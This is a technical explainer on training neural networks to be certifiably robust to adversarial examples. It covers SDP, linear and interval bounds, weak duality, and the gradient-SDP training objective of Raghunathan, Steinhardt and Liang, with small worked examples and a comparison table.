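# Training Neural Networks to Be Certifiable by Semidefinite Relaxation Bounds

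## Robustness certificates and the bounds used to compute them

A robustness certificate for a neural network is a mathematical proof that no change to an input within a stated size can change the network's answer. Such proofs are needed because of adversarial examples, which are inputs, usually images, that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that an otherwise accurate classifier gets them wrong. One way to compute a certificate is semidefinite programming (SDP), a form of convex optimization in which the unknown is a matrix that must have no negative eigenvalues. In 2018, researchers at Stanford added an SDP-based certificate to the training objective so that the trained network would be easy to certify.

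Before certificates, the usual evidence for a network's robustness was that it had withstood the attacks known at the time. This evidence proved unreliable. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, cite one defence that was broken within five days and seven defences from a single conference that one group broke. A proof of robustness covers every attack of the stated size, including attacks not yet invented.

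### The margin and the perturbation ball

A classifier computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. Suppose an input $\bar x$ has correct class $\bar y$. For any other class $y$, the margin at a point $x$ is the score of the wrong class minus the score of the correct one, $f_y(x) - f_{\bar y}(x)$. A negative margin means that the correct class scores higher than $y$, and the classifier errs if any wrong class has a positive margin.

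The perturbation ball is the set of all inputs within distance ε of $\bar x$. Most of the work discussed here measures distance in the ℓ∞ norm, where each pixel may change by at most ε independently of the others. Some of it uses the ℓ2 norm, where ε limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 grey pixels each, the common choice is an ℓ∞ ball with ε = 0.1, a tenth of the range from black to white. The worst-case margin is the largest margin anywhere in the ball:

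$$\ell^*_y(\bar x) = \max_{x \,\in\, B_\varepsilon(\bar x)} \big[ f_y(x) - f_{\bar y}(x) \big].$$

If this number is negative for every wrong class, the network is robust at $\bar x$. But real attackers need not stay inside the ball. Raghunathan and colleagues concede that many successful attacks make changes that are plainly visible but inconspicuous, and a certificate for a small norm ball gives no protection against those.

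### Why the exact answer is out of reach

Most networks in this literature use the ReLU, a unit that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each ReLU is therefore either on or off, and if one knew the state of every ReLU, the network would reduce to a linear function, which is easy to maximize. But as *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains, $n$ ReLUs can produce up to $2^n$ linear sub-problems, or about $10^{90}$ for the paper's 300-ReLU aircraft-collision networks. Its solver, Reluplex, avoids most of the on-or-off decisions by postponing them, but it could still need several hours for one input to a network of that size, according to *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019).

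The verification problem is NP-complete, so a fast general method is unlikely. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that even approximating a ReLU network's maximum within any constant factor is NP-hard, already with one hidden layer. It also shows that, under a standard assumption, brute-force enumeration of the network's linear pieces is essentially the best possible method. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) proves, again under a standard assumption, that the difficulty does not depend on weights lining up exactly, because even after random noise is added to every weight, no exact verifier can be fast on average for every starting network.

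These theorems concern worst-case networks, and Soltanalian says explicitly that they do not show that typical trained networks are hard to verify. Exact verifiers have improved a lot. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe benchmarks that include image classifiers with 17 or more convolutional layers and allow 100 seconds per image. The winning tool combines linear bounds that are quick to compute with branch and bound, a search that splits the problem into cases and discards those a bound can settle. But the time such tools need depends heavily on how the network was trained. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier* reports that one exact method ran fast on networks trained with a linear bound and much slower on ordinary ones. Training would also require recomputing the worst-case margin for every example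 at every gradient step, so a method that takes 100 seconds or more per image is too slow.

### Attacks from below, relaxations from above

The worst-case margin lies between a lower and an upper bound that can both be computed. An attack gives the lower bound. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard strong attack, starts somewhere in the ball and repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the margin, moving back to the nearest point of the ball if a step goes outside. The margin it reaches is the margin of an actual input in the ball, so the true maximum is at least that high. The PGD error is the share of test inputs that the network misclassifies under this attack. It is a lower bound on the error under the worst possible attack, since a better attack might succeed where PGD failed.

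A relaxation gives an upper bound by replacing the hard maximization with an easier one over a larger set, which contains every true combination of neuron values and some impossible ones. Enlarging the set cannot lower the maximum, so the relaxed optimum $L_y$ satisfies $L_y \ge \ell^*_y$. If $L_y$ is negative for every wrong class $y$, the network is certified at that input. If it is positive for any wrong class, the result is inconclusive, because an adversarial example may exist or the relaxation may be loose. The certified error is the share of test inputs that are not certified, and it is an upper bound on the error under any attack in the ball.

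Raghunathan and colleagues trained a four-layer MNIST network against PGD and measured a PGD error of 9% and a certified error of 18% on 1,000 test images at ε = 0.1. The strongest possible attack would therefore fool the network on between 9% and 18% of those images. A bound that is valid but useless, such as one that leaves more than 90% of inputs uncertified, is usually called vacuous.

### Interval, linear and semidefinite bounds

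The relaxations in use fall into three families. A network small enough to work by hand shows how they differ, and Raghunathan and colleagues use it to compare two of them. It has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between −ε and ε, and two hidden units, $z_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ and $z_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. The quantity to maximize is $z_1 + z_2$, whose true maximum is 2ε, reached at $x_1 = ε$, $x_2 = 0$. Suppose for illustration that the classifier errs only when the sum exceeds 2.5ε. The classifier is then robust, and a relaxation proves this if its upper bound on the sum is at most 2.5ε.

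Interval bound propagation (IBP) stores a lower and an upper bound on each neuron's value. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) writes the rule in terms of the centre μ and radius $r$ of these intervals. A layer that computes $Wz + b$ maps the centre to $W\mu + b$ and the radius to $|W|r$, where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU is then applied to both ends of each interval. This takes two matrix products per layer, while an ordinary evaluation takes one. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) states that interval matrix arithmetic takes at most four times as much computation as ordinary arithmetic, even when the weights are intervals too. IBP keeps the computation low by discarding every relation between neurons, which can make its bounds loose. In the small network, both $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ range from −2ε to 2ε, so each ReLU output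 can reach 2ε and IBP bounds their sum by 4ε. The sum cannot reach 4ε, however, because $z_1 = 2ε$ requires $x_2 = ε$, while $z_2 = 2ε$ requires $x_2 = -ε$.

Linear bounds keep track of how each neuron depends on the network's input. If a ReLU's input can range from a negative $s$ to a positive $t$, its output is at least zero, at least its input, and at most the value on the straight line from $(s, 0)$ to $(t, t)$. These three lines enclose a triangle. A linear programming solver can handle all the triangles together, which took Raghunathan and colleagues about five minutes per MNIST image. CROWN and related methods instead propagate linear functions through the network, which takes little more than a forward and a backward pass. In the small network, the upper lines are $z_1 \le (x_1 + x_2)/2 + ε$ and $z_2 \le (x_1 - x_2)/2 + ε$. Adding them cancels $x_2$ and gives the bound $x_1 + 2ε$,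 which is at most $3ε$. This is tighter than the interval bound but still too loose to certify the network, because for a fixed input the linear relaxation lets each ReLU's output take any value in its triangle independently of the other, so both can reach their upper bounds at once.

Semidefinite bounds add the missing coupling between neurons. They collect the products of all pairs of variables into one matrix. A true matrix of products has rank one, but that condition is hard to optimize over, so the relaxation drops it and requires only that the matrix have no negative eigenvalues. This still constrains the entries jointly, so the neurons can't vary independently. The two semidefinite bounds used below are the gradient SDP bound, for networks with one hidden layer, and the ReLU SDP bound, for any number of layers. On the small network, the ReLU SDP bound is $(1 + \sqrt{2})ε$, or about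 2.41ε. It is the only one of the three bounds below 2.5ε, so it alone proves the classifier robust. This advantage depends on having several neurons to couple, and for a single ReLU the triangle relaxation is tighter.

Coupling neurons in a semidefinite relaxation takes a lot of time and memory. In *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020) report that for interior-point methods, the usual general-purpose SDP solvers, time grows with the sixth power of the number of neurons and memory with the fourth. They estimate that 10,000 neurons would require about 10 petabytes of memory. Specialized solvers do much better, but in *SDP-CROWN*, Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) still describe SDP methods as prohibitive above roughly 10,000 neurons. They propose a hybrid method that uses the semidefinite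 relaxation to derive a better linear bound for ℓ2 perturbations, with one extra parameter per layer, and they run it on a network of 65,000 neurons. Linear propagation is weakest for ℓ2 perturbations because it first encloses the ℓ2 ball in a box, and in $n$ dimensions the corners of that box are $\sqrt{n}$ times as far from the center as the surface of the ball.

### Weak duality

A fact from optimization theory makes linear and semidefinite bounds far more practical than these costs suggest. Suppose the task is to maximize $\varphi(x)$ subject to constraints $g_k(x) \ge 0$. Choose any non-negative numbers $\lambda_k$, the dual variables, which act as prices on the constraints. Then

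$$\max_{x:\; g_k(x) \ge 0} \varphi(x) \;\le\; \max_x \Big[ \varphi(x) + \sum_k \lambda_k\, g_k(x) \Big].$$

This inequality, known as weak duality, holds because the added terms are zero or positive at any point that satisfies the constraints, so the bracketed expression is at least $\varphi(x)$ there. The right-hand side is also maximized over a larger set of points. Every permitted choice of multipliers therefore gives a valid bound, though the choice affects how tight it is.

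For example, in the small network, we can give each ReLU's sloping upper line a weight of λ and its flat interval limit of 2ε a weight of 1 − λ, for any λ between 0 and 1. The resulting bound on $z_1 + z_2$ is $(4 - λ)ε$, which is the interval bound at λ = 0 and the linear bound at λ = 1. Stopping the solver early at λ = 0.8 still proves that the sum never exceeds 3.2ε. Stopping a direct search for the relaxed maximum early proves no upper bound, because the value reached so far is below that maximum.

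Dathathri and colleagues build their solver on this property. It adjusts the dual variables step by step and can stop as soon as the bound is tight enough, and its memory use grows linearly with the number of neurons. The bound contains the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix. They approximate this eigenvalue during the search, which takes 0.2 seconds per step on a large convolutional network, but the final certificate requires the exact value, which takes about five minutes to compute.

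*Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) treats the dual variables as extra parameters that the optimizer updates together with the network's weights. Since any values of these variables give a valid bound, the penalty term in the training objective already contains a certificate for the current network, and obtaining it doesn't require solving an SDP.

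### Two strategies, and the case for minimizing an upper bound

One response to a loose bound is certified training, which minimizes or constrains a chosen bound during training to produce a network on which that bound is tight. This is possible because looseness depends on the network. The triangle relaxation, for example, is exact for any ReLU that stays on, or stays off, throughout the perturbation ball, and training can produce more of these ReLUs. In *Certified Defenses*, Raghunathan and colleagues compare this to software, where proving things about an arbitrary program is hopeless in general but people can write programs with a proof in mind.

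The other option is to train the network in any way and then look for a bound tight enough to certify it. Dathathri and colleagues call such networks verification-agnostic and give several reasons for wanting to verify them. Some training methods produce networks that resist attacks well but are hard to verify. Training pipelines in production systems are often hard to change. Sometimes a neural network also defines the property to be verified, such as a generative model of changes in lighting, so part of the problem stays verification-agnostic however the classifier is trained. Current practice combines the two strategies. According to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), interval bounds are preferred during training, while branch-and-bound verifiers use tighter bounds afterwards.

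*Certified Defenses* argues for training on an upper bound on the worst-case loss because adversarial training minimizes only a lower bound. Adversarial training finds a strong perturbation of each example and adjusts the weights to classify it correctly. Let $L(θ)$ be the true worst-case loss of a network with weights $θ$, and let $L(θ) - a(θ)$ be the loss under the attack, where $a(θ) \ge 0$ is the amount by which the attack falls short. An optimizer can reduce the attack loss by making $L$ small or by making $a$ large, which means finding weights on which the attack works badly. Raghunathan and colleagues point to defences where $a$ grew. The loss surface became sharply curved around the training points, the gradient there stopped being informative, and a weak gradient-based attack failed while stronger ones succeeded.

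An upper bound reverses the incentive. The objective is now $L(θ) + b(θ)$, where $b(θ) \ge 0$ is the looseness of the relaxation. Because a loose bound raises the objective, the optimizer moves away from weights on which the bound is loose. The true loss is never higher than the final value of the objective.

This argument is about safety and doesn't show how good the resulting network will be. The optimizer also moves away from robust networks on which $b$ is large, and such networks exist. One of the five networks that Raghunathan and colleagues trained for the same paper was trained adversarially against PGD. It held up well under attack, but their SDP bound on its error was far above the error that PGD achieved.

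## How the 2018 SDP bound is derived and trained

The gradient SDP bound applies to a network with one layer of hidden units. The network multiplies the input $x$, a vector of $d$ pixel values, by a matrix $W$ that has one row of weights for each of the $m$ hidden units. It applies an activation function σ, here the ReLU, to each of the $m$ results, and each class score is a weighted sum of the outputs. Papers often call this a two-layer network because it has two sets of weights. For one wrong class, let $v$ be the second-layer weights of that class minus those of the correct class. The margin is then

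$$f(x) = v^\top \sigma(Wx).$$

At a correctly classified input $\bar x$, the wrong class's score minus the correct class's score is negative. Raghunathan and colleagues bound how much this difference can rise when the input moves anywhere in the perturbation ball. If the largest possible rise is smaller than the correct class's lead at $\bar x$, no attack in the ball can make the network choose the wrong class.

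### From the margin to its gradient

For a linear classifier with margin $f(x) = w^\top x$, the most an attacker can raise the margin by changing each pixel by at most ε is $ε\|w\|_1$, where the ℓ1 norm $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Each pixel $j$ can add at most $ε|w_j|$, and the attacker achieves this for every pixel at once by moving each one by ε in the direction of its weight's sign.

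In a neural network the gradient $\nabla f(x)$, which contains the slope of the margin with respect to each pixel, takes the place of $w$. But it varies from point to point. Using only the gradient at $\bar x$ gives an approximation, and an early attack, the Fast Gradient Sign Method, picks its perturbation in exactly this way. The approximation fails when the margin curves sharply near $\bar x$, which is how some of the defences mentioned earlier came to look robust. Raghunathan and colleagues instead add up the slopes along the whole straight line from $\bar x$ to the attacked input $\tilde x$:

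$$f(\tilde x) = f(\bar x) + \int_0^1 \nabla f\big(\bar x + \tau(\tilde x - \bar x)\big)^\top (\tilde x - \bar x)\, d\tau.$$

This is an identity, with no approximation in it. Every point on the line lies in the ball, and no pixel changes by more than ε, so the linear argument applies at each point:

$$f(\tilde x) \;\le\; f(\bar x) + \varepsilon \max_{x \in B_\varepsilon(\bar x)} \|\nabla f(x)\|_1 .$$

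The inequality uses the steepest slope in the ball for the whole path from the centre to the perturbed input. For a single ReLU with one input and a ball of radius $ε$ centred at $-ε/2$, the slope is 0 until the input reaches 0 and 1 after that, so the output can rise by only $ε/2$, but the bound is $ε$.

### Activation derivatives as free variables

By the chain rule, the gradient of the margin is

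$$\nabla f(x) = W^\top \mathrm{diag}(v)\, \sigma'(Wx),$$

where $\mathrm{diag}(v)$ is the matrix with $v$ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The input affects this expression only through $\sigma'(Wx)$, a list with a 1 for each hidden unit that is on and a 0 for each one that is off. Finding out which on-off patterns occur somewhere in the ball is the hard combinatorial problem from the previous section. The bound avoids it by allowing every pattern, and everything in between, whether or not any input produces it:

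$$\|\nabla f(x)\|_1 \;\le\; \max_{s \in [0,1]^m} \|W^\top \mathrm{diag}(v)\, s\|_1 \;=\; \max_{s \in [0,1]^m,\; t \in [-1,1]^d} t^\top W^\top \mathrm{diag}(v)\, s .$$

The equality holds because the sum of the absolute values of a vector $z$ is the largest value that $t^\top z$ can take when every entry of $t$ lies between −1 and 1. Multiplying the new variable $t$ by $ε$ gives a perturbation of the image. The same steps work for any activation function whose slope stays between 0 and 1. A sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4, so the bound on the rise shrinks by a factor of four for sigmoid networks.

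The maximum now depends only on the network's weights, not on the input $\bar x$. The problem is a quadratic program because each term of its objective contains the product of one entry of $t$ and one entry of $s$. It is still hard to solve, and Raghunathan and colleagues compare it to MAXCUT, the problem of dividing the nodes of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness* (Wang, Prakriya and Jha, 2022) proves that the quadratic program is MAXSNP-hard, so unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the maximum on every network.

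### The matrix M and the semidefinite relaxation

MAXCUT has a well-known semidefinite relaxation, published by Goemans and Williamson in 1995, and the 2018 method copies it. The relaxation needs all variables on the same scale, so the derivation replaces $s$ by $(\mathbf{1}+s)/2$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones and the new $s$ runs from −1 to 1. The quadratic program becomes

$$\max_{s \in [-1,1]^m,\; t \in [-1,1]^d} \tfrac12\, t^\top W^\top \mathrm{diag}(v)\,(\mathbf{1}+s) .$$

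Multiplying out the bracket gives two terms, $\tfrac12 t^\top W^\top v$ and $\tfrac12 t^\top W^\top \mathrm{diag}(v)\, s$. The first is linear in $t$. To turn it into a product of two variables as well, put a constant 1 in front of the others and write $y = (1, t, s)$. The aim is a symmetric matrix $M$ for which $\tfrac14 y^\top M y$ equals the objective. A symmetric matrix counts each product of two different entries twice, so the linear term belongs in the block where the constant meets $t$, and the other term belongs where $t$ meets $s$:

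$$M = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & v^\top W & 0 \\ W^\top v & 0 & W^\top \mathrm{diag}(v) \\ 0 & \mathrm{diag}(v)\, W & 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

Unlike the matrix derived here, the one printed in *Certified Defenses* pairs the constant with $s$ and leaves the block for the constant and $t$ empty. This corresponds to the objective $\tfrac12(\mathbf{1}+t)^\top W^\top \mathrm{diag}(v)\, s$, which applies the shift by one to the wrong variable. Used as printed, the matrix can certify a network that is not robust. For example, with $W = [1, -1]$, $v = 1$ and the ball centred at zero, the network computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, and its output rises by 2ε at $x = (ε, -ε)$. The printed matrix gives a bound of ε, while the matrix derived here gives 2ε. Wang and colleagues restate the 2018 program with the constant paired with $t$ and show that it agrees with their own derivation. The equation just before the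 matrix in *Certified Defenses* is also correct, so the error is probably a misprint.

The relaxation itself takes one more step. Write $\langle M, P\rangle$ for the sum of the products of matching entries of two matrices. Then $y^\top M y = \langle M, P \rangle$ with $P = yy^\top$. This $P$ has no negative eigenvalues (written $P \succeq 0$), its diagonal entries are at most one, and it has rank one. The relaxation drops the rank condition, a step that turns any quadratic program into an SDP, as *Lecture 13* (2019), a set of course notes on certified defences, points out. Here the result is

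$$f(\tilde x) \;\le\; f(\bar x) + \varepsilon\, G, \qquad G = \tfrac14 \max_{P \succeq 0,\; \mathrm{diag}(P) \le 1} \langle M, P \rangle .$$

The relaxation replaces each entry of $y$, a number between −1 and 1, with a vector of length at most one, and each product of two entries with the inner product of their vectors. Because the vectors can point in any direction, not just along one line, the relaxed maximum can exceed the true one.

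Raghunathan and colleagues offered this relaxation as a heuristic, without a guarantee on how loose it could be. Wang and colleagues showed that the SDP's optimal value is at most Grothendieck's constant times that of the quadratic program. The constant's exact value is unknown, but it is below 1.783. On a small MNIST network with 16 hidden units, where they could enumerate every on-off pattern, the largest ℓ1 gradient norm over free patterns was 175.24 and their equivalent SDP gave 185.18, less than 6% more.

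An efficient method with a better guarantee is unlikely to exist. Wang and colleagues report that Raghavendra and Steurer proved in 2009 that improving on Grothendieck's constant for a closely related matrix norm is NP-hard under the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about how hard certain problems are to approximate. The hardness carries over to the gradient problem because any instance of the norm problem can be turned into a network by giving every hidden unit a duplicate with the opposite output weight. But the guarantee covers only the step from the quadratic program to the SDP. The two earlier steps, which assume the steepest slope throughout and treat the activation derivatives as free variables, can loosen the bound much more.

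With ten classes there are 45 pairs, and each pair has its own $v$, $M$ and constant $G$. The order of the classes in a pair does not matter, because swapping them flips the sign of $v$, and flipping the sign of $t$ undoes this. Once the 45 constants are known, certifying an image takes one evaluation of the network and nine comparisons. The bound is proportional to ε, so the same constants also give a certified radius for every image. If the correct class scores 3 higher than another class and $G$ for that pair is 20, the other class cannot overtake it for any ε below 0.15.

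### The dual: a largest eigenvalue

Raghunathan and colleagues needed about ten minutes per pair to compute the 45 constants with a general-purpose solver, or around eight hours for one network. This is acceptable once, after training, but the constants depend on the weights, which change many thousands of times during training. The dual problem avoids repeating this computation after every change.

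Let $D = d + m + 1$ be the number of rows of $M$, and choose any vector $c$ of $D$ numbers. Splitting $M$ into $M - \mathrm{diag}(c)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(c)$ gives, for every permitted $P$,

$$\langle M, P\rangle = \langle M - \mathrm{diag}(c),\, P\rangle + \sum_{j} c_j P_{jj} \;\le\; D\,\lambda^+_{\max}\big(M - \mathrm{diag}(c)\big) + \sum_j \max(c_j, 0).$$

Here $\lambda^+_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue, or zero if all eigenvalues are negative. The second sum is easy to bound because every $P_{jj}$ lies between 0 and 1. The other term is the inner product of a matrix with $P$. Because $P$ is positive semidefinite, this is at most the matrix's $\lambda^+_{\max}$ times the sum of $P$'s diagonal entries, and that sum is at most $D$ because there are $D$ entries, each at most 1.

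The entries of $c$ are the dual variables from the previous section's duality argument, one for each limit on a diagonal entry of $P$. Any choice of $c$ gives a valid upper bound on $4G$, and the appendix of *Certified Defenses* shows that the best choice makes the bound equal $4G$. The proof adds the constraint that the diagonal of $P$ sums to at most $D$, which the existing limits already imply, and then swaps the maximum over $P$ and the minimum over $c$.

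The exchange also simplifies training. In the primal form, the bound is a maximum over matrices, so minimizing it over the weights would require solving an inner problem at every step. Both problems are minimizations in the dual form, so a single optimizer can adjust the weights to lower the loss and tighten the bound at the same time.

### The training objective and one step of it

The objective adds the dual bound for every pair of classes to an ordinary classification loss. Writing $V$ for the matrix of second-layer weights and $κ_{ij}$ for the strength of the penalty on classes $i$ and $j$, it is

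$$\min_{W,\,V,\,c}\; \sum_n \ell(W, V; x_n, y_n) + \sum_{i<j} \kappa_{ij} \Big[ D\, \lambda^+_{\max}\big(M^{ij} - \mathrm{diag}(c^{ij})\big) + \sum_k \max(c^{ij}_k, 0) \Big].$$

The MNIST network has 784 input pixels and 500 hidden units, so $D$ is 1,285. The 45 vectors $c^{ij}$ add 57,825 trainable numbers to the network's 397,000 weights.

The classification loss ℓ is the hinge loss, which is zero once the correct class leads every other class by a fixed amount and grows in proportion to any shortfall. Minimizing it increases the lead, while the penalty reduces how much an attack can shrink that lead. The perturbation size ε enters the objective only through the choice of $κ$. If the hinge loss is averaged over the training examples, setting every $κ_{ij}$ to at least $ε/4$ makes the objective an upper bound on the average worst-case hinge loss, because the loss never rises by more than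 the lead falls. Raghunathan and colleagues instead tuned $κ$ using the PGD error at ε = 0.1, and chose 0.05 when all pairs shared one value.

Each training step first computes the classification loss and its gradient in the usual way. The slow part is finding the largest eigenvalue of each pair's matrix and the corresponding eigenvector, so each step picks one class at random and handles only the nine pairs that contain it, rather than all 45. Each pair is therefore updated once every five steps on average.

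The Lanczos algorithm finds the eigenvector by repeatedly multiplying the matrix by a vector and extracting the dominant direction from the results. Each multiplication takes little computation because the structure of $M$ reduces it to one product with $W$ and one with its transpose, much like a forward and a backward pass through the first layer. Lanczos occasionally fails to converge when the two largest eigenvalues are nearly equal, and the implementation then uses a slower full decomposition.

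The eigenvector supplies the gradient of the penalty. Suppose it has length one and splits into parts $(q_0, q_t, q_s)$ that match the constant, $t$ and $s$. When a matrix changes slightly, its largest eigenvalue changes by the same quadratic form that the eigenvector defines, and for $M$ this form is

$$q^\top M q = 2 \sum_{k=1}^m v_k\, (W_k \cdot q_t)\,(q_0 + q_{s,k}),$$

where $W_k$ is the row of weights for hidden unit $k$. The vector $q_t$ is a pattern of pixel changes, $W_k \cdot q_t$ is the response of unit $k$ to it, and $q_0 + q_{s,k}$ measures how far the unit is switched on. The eigenvector is thus a relaxed version of an attack, and a gradient step shrinks the weights that contribute most to it. In adversarial training each perturbation belongs to one image, while this one belongs to the network as a whole.

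The same eigenvector also gives the gradient for the dual variables. For a positive $c_k$, the penalty has slope $1 - D q_k^2$, so gradient descent raises $c_k$ only when $q_k^2$ is greater than $1/D$, which is the average because the squares sum to one. The Adam optimizer updates $W$, $V$ and $c$ together. Its learning rate starts at $10^{-3}$ and falls tenfold every 30 passes through the data until it reaches $10^{-5}$.

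An image is certified only if its bound is negative for all nine wrong classes, so certification depends on the largest of the nine bounds. Certain pairs of classes produced the largest bound much more often than others. Raghunathan and colleagues therefore made each penalty strength $κ_{ij}$ proportional to how often its pair did so on the training data, recomputing the proportions every 20 passes. The resulting network had lower PGD error and lower certified error than the one trained with equal strengths.

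At any point in training, a quarter of the bracket in the objective is an upper bound on $G$ for that pair, and multiplying it by ε gives the certificate. On the MNIST network these bounds came very close to those from solving the SDPs in full, and the researchers used them to track robustness during training and to choose hyperparameters. A strict certificate again needs the exact eigenvalue, because Lanczos approaches it from below. For a matrix with 1,285 rows, computing it at the end of training takes little time.

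### A network with two hidden units

The small network from the previous section fits this scheme with $W = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{bmatrix}$ and $v = (1, 1)$. Its output can rise by exactly 2ε over the ball, which is centred at zero. In the order $(1, t_1, t_2, s_1, s_2)$ the matrix is

$$M = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 2 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 & 0 & 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & -1 & 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

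(Because $W$ is symmetric and both entries of $v$ are equal, the misprinted formula happens to give nearly the same matrix, with the constant attached to $s_1$ instead of $t_1$, and the same bound.)

In the relaxed problem the five variables are vectors of length one. Call the vector for the constant $e$. The quantity to maximize is

$$\tfrac12 \big[\, t_1 \cdot (2e + s_1 + s_2) + t_2 \cdot (s_1 - s_2) \,\big].$$

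The best $t_1$ and $t_2$ point along the vectors they multiply, so each term becomes the length of the vector in it. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ lie on opposite sides of $e$, each at an angle θ to it, the value is $1 + \cos θ + \sin θ$. At θ = 0 both units are fully on and the value is 2, which is the true answer. At θ = 45° the value is $1 + \sqrt 2$, or about 2.41, although no on-off pattern corresponds to that arrangement.

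The dual proves that no other arrangement does better. With

$$c = (2,\; 2 + \sqrt2,\; \sqrt2,\; \sqrt2,\; \sqrt2),$$

the largest eigenvalue of $M - \mathrm{diag}(c)$ is exactly zero, so only the sum of the entries of $c$ counts. That sum is $4 + 4\sqrt2$, and a quarter of it is $1 + \sqrt2$. The gradient SDP bound on the rise is therefore $(1 + \sqrt 2)ε$. At this centre it coincides with the ReLU SDP bound, and it is lower than the linear bound of 3ε and the interval bound of 4ε. The quadratic program has the value 2ε here, so the whole excess of 0.41ε comes from dropping the rank-one condition.

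Tuning $c$ tightens the bound in this example. With $c = 0$, the largest eigenvalue is $\sqrt 6$ and the bound is $\tfrac{5\sqrt6}{4}ε$, about 3.06ε, which is valid but looser than the linear bound. The squared entries of the eigenvector are $\tfrac13, \tfrac12, 0, \tfrac1{12}$ and $\tfrac1{12}$. Only the first two exceed the average of $\tfrac15$, so gradient descent raises only the first two entries of $c$. One step of size 1 sets $c$ to $(\tfrac23, \tfrac32, 0, 0, 0)$ and lowers the bound to about 2.50ε. That single step achieves most of the possible improvement, which helps to explain why dual variables that are only updated alongside the weights during training can still give good certificates.

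### A unit that stays off

The ranking reverses for a network with one input and one hidden unit, $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, when the ball is centred at $-5ε$. The input ranges from $-6ε$ to $-4ε$, so the unit is always off and the output is always zero. Interval bounds give zero because the ReLU maps both ends of the interval to zero. Linear bounds also give zero, because they need the triangle relaxation only for units that can switch between on and off.

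The gradient SDP bound still adds $ε$ because its variable $s$ may take the value for "on", which gives the unit a slope of one. Moving the centre to $-500ε$ would not change the result. In a larger network, a hidden unit considered alone adds $|v_k|\,\|W_k\|_1\, ε$ in the same way, however far the input is from switching it on, although the contributions of several units can partly cancel.

Two simpler bounds, which Raghunathan and colleagues use for comparison, share this defect. The spectral bound on the rise is $ε\sqrt{d}\,\|W\|_2\,\|v\|_2$, where $\|W\|_2$ is the largest factor by which $W$ can lengthen a vector. The Frobenius bound replaces $\|W\|_2$ with the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $W$. It is never tighter than the spectral bound, but its penalty is easier to train with because it is close to ordinary weight decay.

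| Bound on the rise in output | Two hidden units, centre 0 | One unit that stays off |
|---|---|---|
| True maximum | 2ε | 0 |
| Gradient SDP, best $c$ | 2.41ε | ε |
| Gradient SDP, $c = 0$ | 3.06ε | 1.06ε |
| Spectral | 2.83ε | ε |
| Frobenius | 4ε | ε |
| Linear | 3ε | 0 |
| Interval | 4ε | 0 |

Neither the gradient SDP bound nor the linear bound is therefore always tighter, as Raghunathan and colleagues also note. A linear bound improves when units stay on or stay off across the ball. This doesn't help the gradient SDP bound, which improves when the weights are small or when their contributions cancel in every on-off pattern. A network trained for one bound won't necessarily do well on the other, and on MNIST each bound was vacuous on the network trained for the other.

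### What the bound gives up

The unit that stays off is one example of a general weakness. The bound limits the gradient over the whole input space, while a certificate needs a limit only inside one small ball. In their later paper on the ReLU SDP bound, Raghunathan and colleagues observe that an ordinary network may have small gradients near real images and large ones elsewhere, and the gradient SDP bound has to cover both. An image on which the network is very stable is therefore easier to certify with this bound only if the correct class has a larger lead.

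The bound can also include slopes that the function never has. For example, $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ equals $x$, so its slope is one everywhere, and exactly one of the two units is on at any nonzero input. With free derivatives, both units can be on together, so the bound is 2ε, although the function rises by at most ε. Wang and colleagues call the underlying quantity the "formal" Lipschitz constant because it counts on-off patterns that exist in the formula for the gradient but may not exist in the network. They add that the true constant depends on the biases, the constants added to each unit's input, which determine where units switch; free derivatives ignore the biases.

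In return, the method needs one constant per pair of classes, whereas other relaxations need a separate calculation for each image. The penalty in the training objective therefore does not depend on the training examples, and the computation it requires does not grow with their number.

*Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks* (Chen, Magron and colleagues, 2020) restores the missing information by tying each unit's derivative $u$ to the unit's input $z$. It requires $u(u - 1) = 0$, which makes $u$ either 0 or 1, and $(u - \tfrac12) z \ge 0$, which makes $u$ equal to 1 when $z$ is positive and 0 when $z$ is negative. The method can also restrict the network's input to a given ball, which would force the derivative of the inactive unit in the example above to be zero.

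Their relaxation of this problem is a larger SDP. On a random network with 80 inputs and 80 hidden units, it bounded the global Lipschitz constant by 2.68 in about ten seconds. A linear programming method that leaves the derivatives free gave a bound of 4.68 in 71 seconds, and random sampling found slopes up to 1.86. Some of the improvement over linear programming may come from the stronger type of relaxation rather than the better description of the derivatives. The standard version of their SDP becomes impractical at around 1,000 inputs, so they use a heuristic version that needs less computation.

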